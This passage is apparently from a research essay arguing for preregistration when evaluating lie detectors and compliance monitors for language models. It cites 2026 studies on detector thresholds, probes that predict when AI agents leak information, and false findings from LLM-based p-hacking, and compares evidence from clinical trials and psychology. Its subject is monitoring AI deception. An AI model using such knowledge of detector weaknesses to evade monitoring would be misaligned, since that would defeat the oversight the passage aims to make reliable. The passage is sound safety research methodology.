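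*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports a similar near miss. The preregistered rule required a detector to beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of 20 subject areas, but it did so in only 11. The researchers also found that an earlier calculation had accidentally left out the strongest baseline, and that one passing result had depended on the computer rounding a corrected p-value of 0.05 to just below 0.05. They reported the failure along with the average scores, 0.952 for the detector and 0.925 for the baselines, which are more informative than whether the detector won in 11 or 12 subject areas.

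A protocol can avoid some of these arguments by defining an intermediate result in advance. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) froze its thresholds and verdicts together. When one gain was 6.4 percentage points, below the required 8.25, the verdict was "unclear". The developer of a lie detector could likewise declare success if the whole confidence interval is above the threshold, failure if it is all below, and an unclear result if the interval contains the threshold. The 0.9365 result would have been unclear under this rule.

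### Objections to preregistration

Preregistration allows researchers to run unplanned analyses, as long as the paper labels them, so it can work even in a field as new as lie detection for language models. For example, nobody knew in advance that the role-play direction would work on Qwen only at a late layer, and a researcher who could look only at the planned layer would have missed this. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, pilot, or "rule before running", which means that the researchers thought of the analysis late but wrote down how they would interpret the result before seeing it.

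Exploration can also be the most useful part of a preregistered study. In *Not One Belief* (2026), both preregistered predictions about a model's confidence failed. One was that a model would state higher confidence after a user tried to persuade it, but its stated confidence fell by 0.17. The researchers reported both failures and built the rest of the paper on an unplanned observation, which they labelled exploratory. Another team can test that observation on new data.

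A developer can defeat preregistration by looking at the test results before writing the protocol. A public registry can't rule this out when the test data already exist. Developers can at least state what they knew when they froze the protocol, as *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) does for three probes that predict whether an AI agent will leak information. The researchers froze the first probe's layer, weights and threshold before collecting the test episodes. When they froze the second, they already had the episodes and knew how many contained leaks, but had not compared any predictions with the labels. They froze the third after analysing the same episodes for a different test. Readers can therefore give the first result the most weight.

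Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose making peeking impossible by running the final test on a model that doesn't exist yet. They tried 11 ways of prompting models on questions with known answers, such as how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. When a prompt produced a false finding on one model, they tried it on the next model released. The false finding disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for a task about food diaries. They then preregistered the experiment, and six of seven false findings disappeared on the first eligible model released afterwards.

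Testing a frozen detector on a new model would suit a judge, because a developer can reuse the same prompt with the new model. A probe needs retraining for each new model, and a drop in its score could reflect either optimistic bias or a real difference between the models. Collecting new transcripts from the same model after freezing the probe would separate these explanations.

Developers also have to accept that they can use the test set only once. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use their two-part form on a task of predicting depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan instead of listing options. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three described steps that would have reused the test data, such as trying other settings. They had just completed a form meant to prevent this, so it is safer for someone else to hold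 the test set.

A frozen test can still use poor labels, because preregistration fixes any labelling errors along with everything else. If Hopkins and colleagues had frozen their first, rule-based labels, they would have kept the roughly 25% that GPT-5 later changed. A protocol can require a second labeller to check a sample before anyone scores the detector, and can set the number of disagreements that would stop the test. The Echoblast check was meant to do this, but the researchers went ahead when it failed. No protocol can settle whether a role-played falsehood counts as a lie.

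### Evidence from other fields

Researchers can also register a vague plan or ignore a detailed one. No study has measured how preregistration affects reported lie-detector accuracy, but other fields have used it for longer.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57%) found a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all registered before publication, only 2 (8%) did. Other things also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole difference. But 12 of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers hadn't named a main outcome in advance, they might have reported those trials as successes, much as researchers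 testing a lie detector could lead with the dataset on which it did best.

*Study preregistration* reports a similar gap for an early parapsychology registry. In the preregistered studies, 16% of the hypotheses had significant support, compared with 46.6% in studies without preregistration.

Results in other fields are weaker. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with similar studies that weren't preregistered. It did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies, although three earlier comparisons had found fewer positive results. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of preregistered papers with a hypothesis fully supported it, compared with 56% of papers that weren't preregistered. The difference is likely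 small because in 69% of those preregistered papers, the registered document had no hypothesis or a different one. According to *Best Laid Plans*, most deviations from preregistered plans in psychology are unreported or reported unsystematically.

A preregistration's level of detail seems to matter most. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analysed 15,992 test statistics from economics trials. They found no evidence that preregistration alone reduced selective reporting, but they saw signs of less selective reporting in trials that also had a written analysis plan. For a lie detector, registering only a title and a research question would leave open the choices that inflate the score, namely the layer, prompt, threshold and metric.
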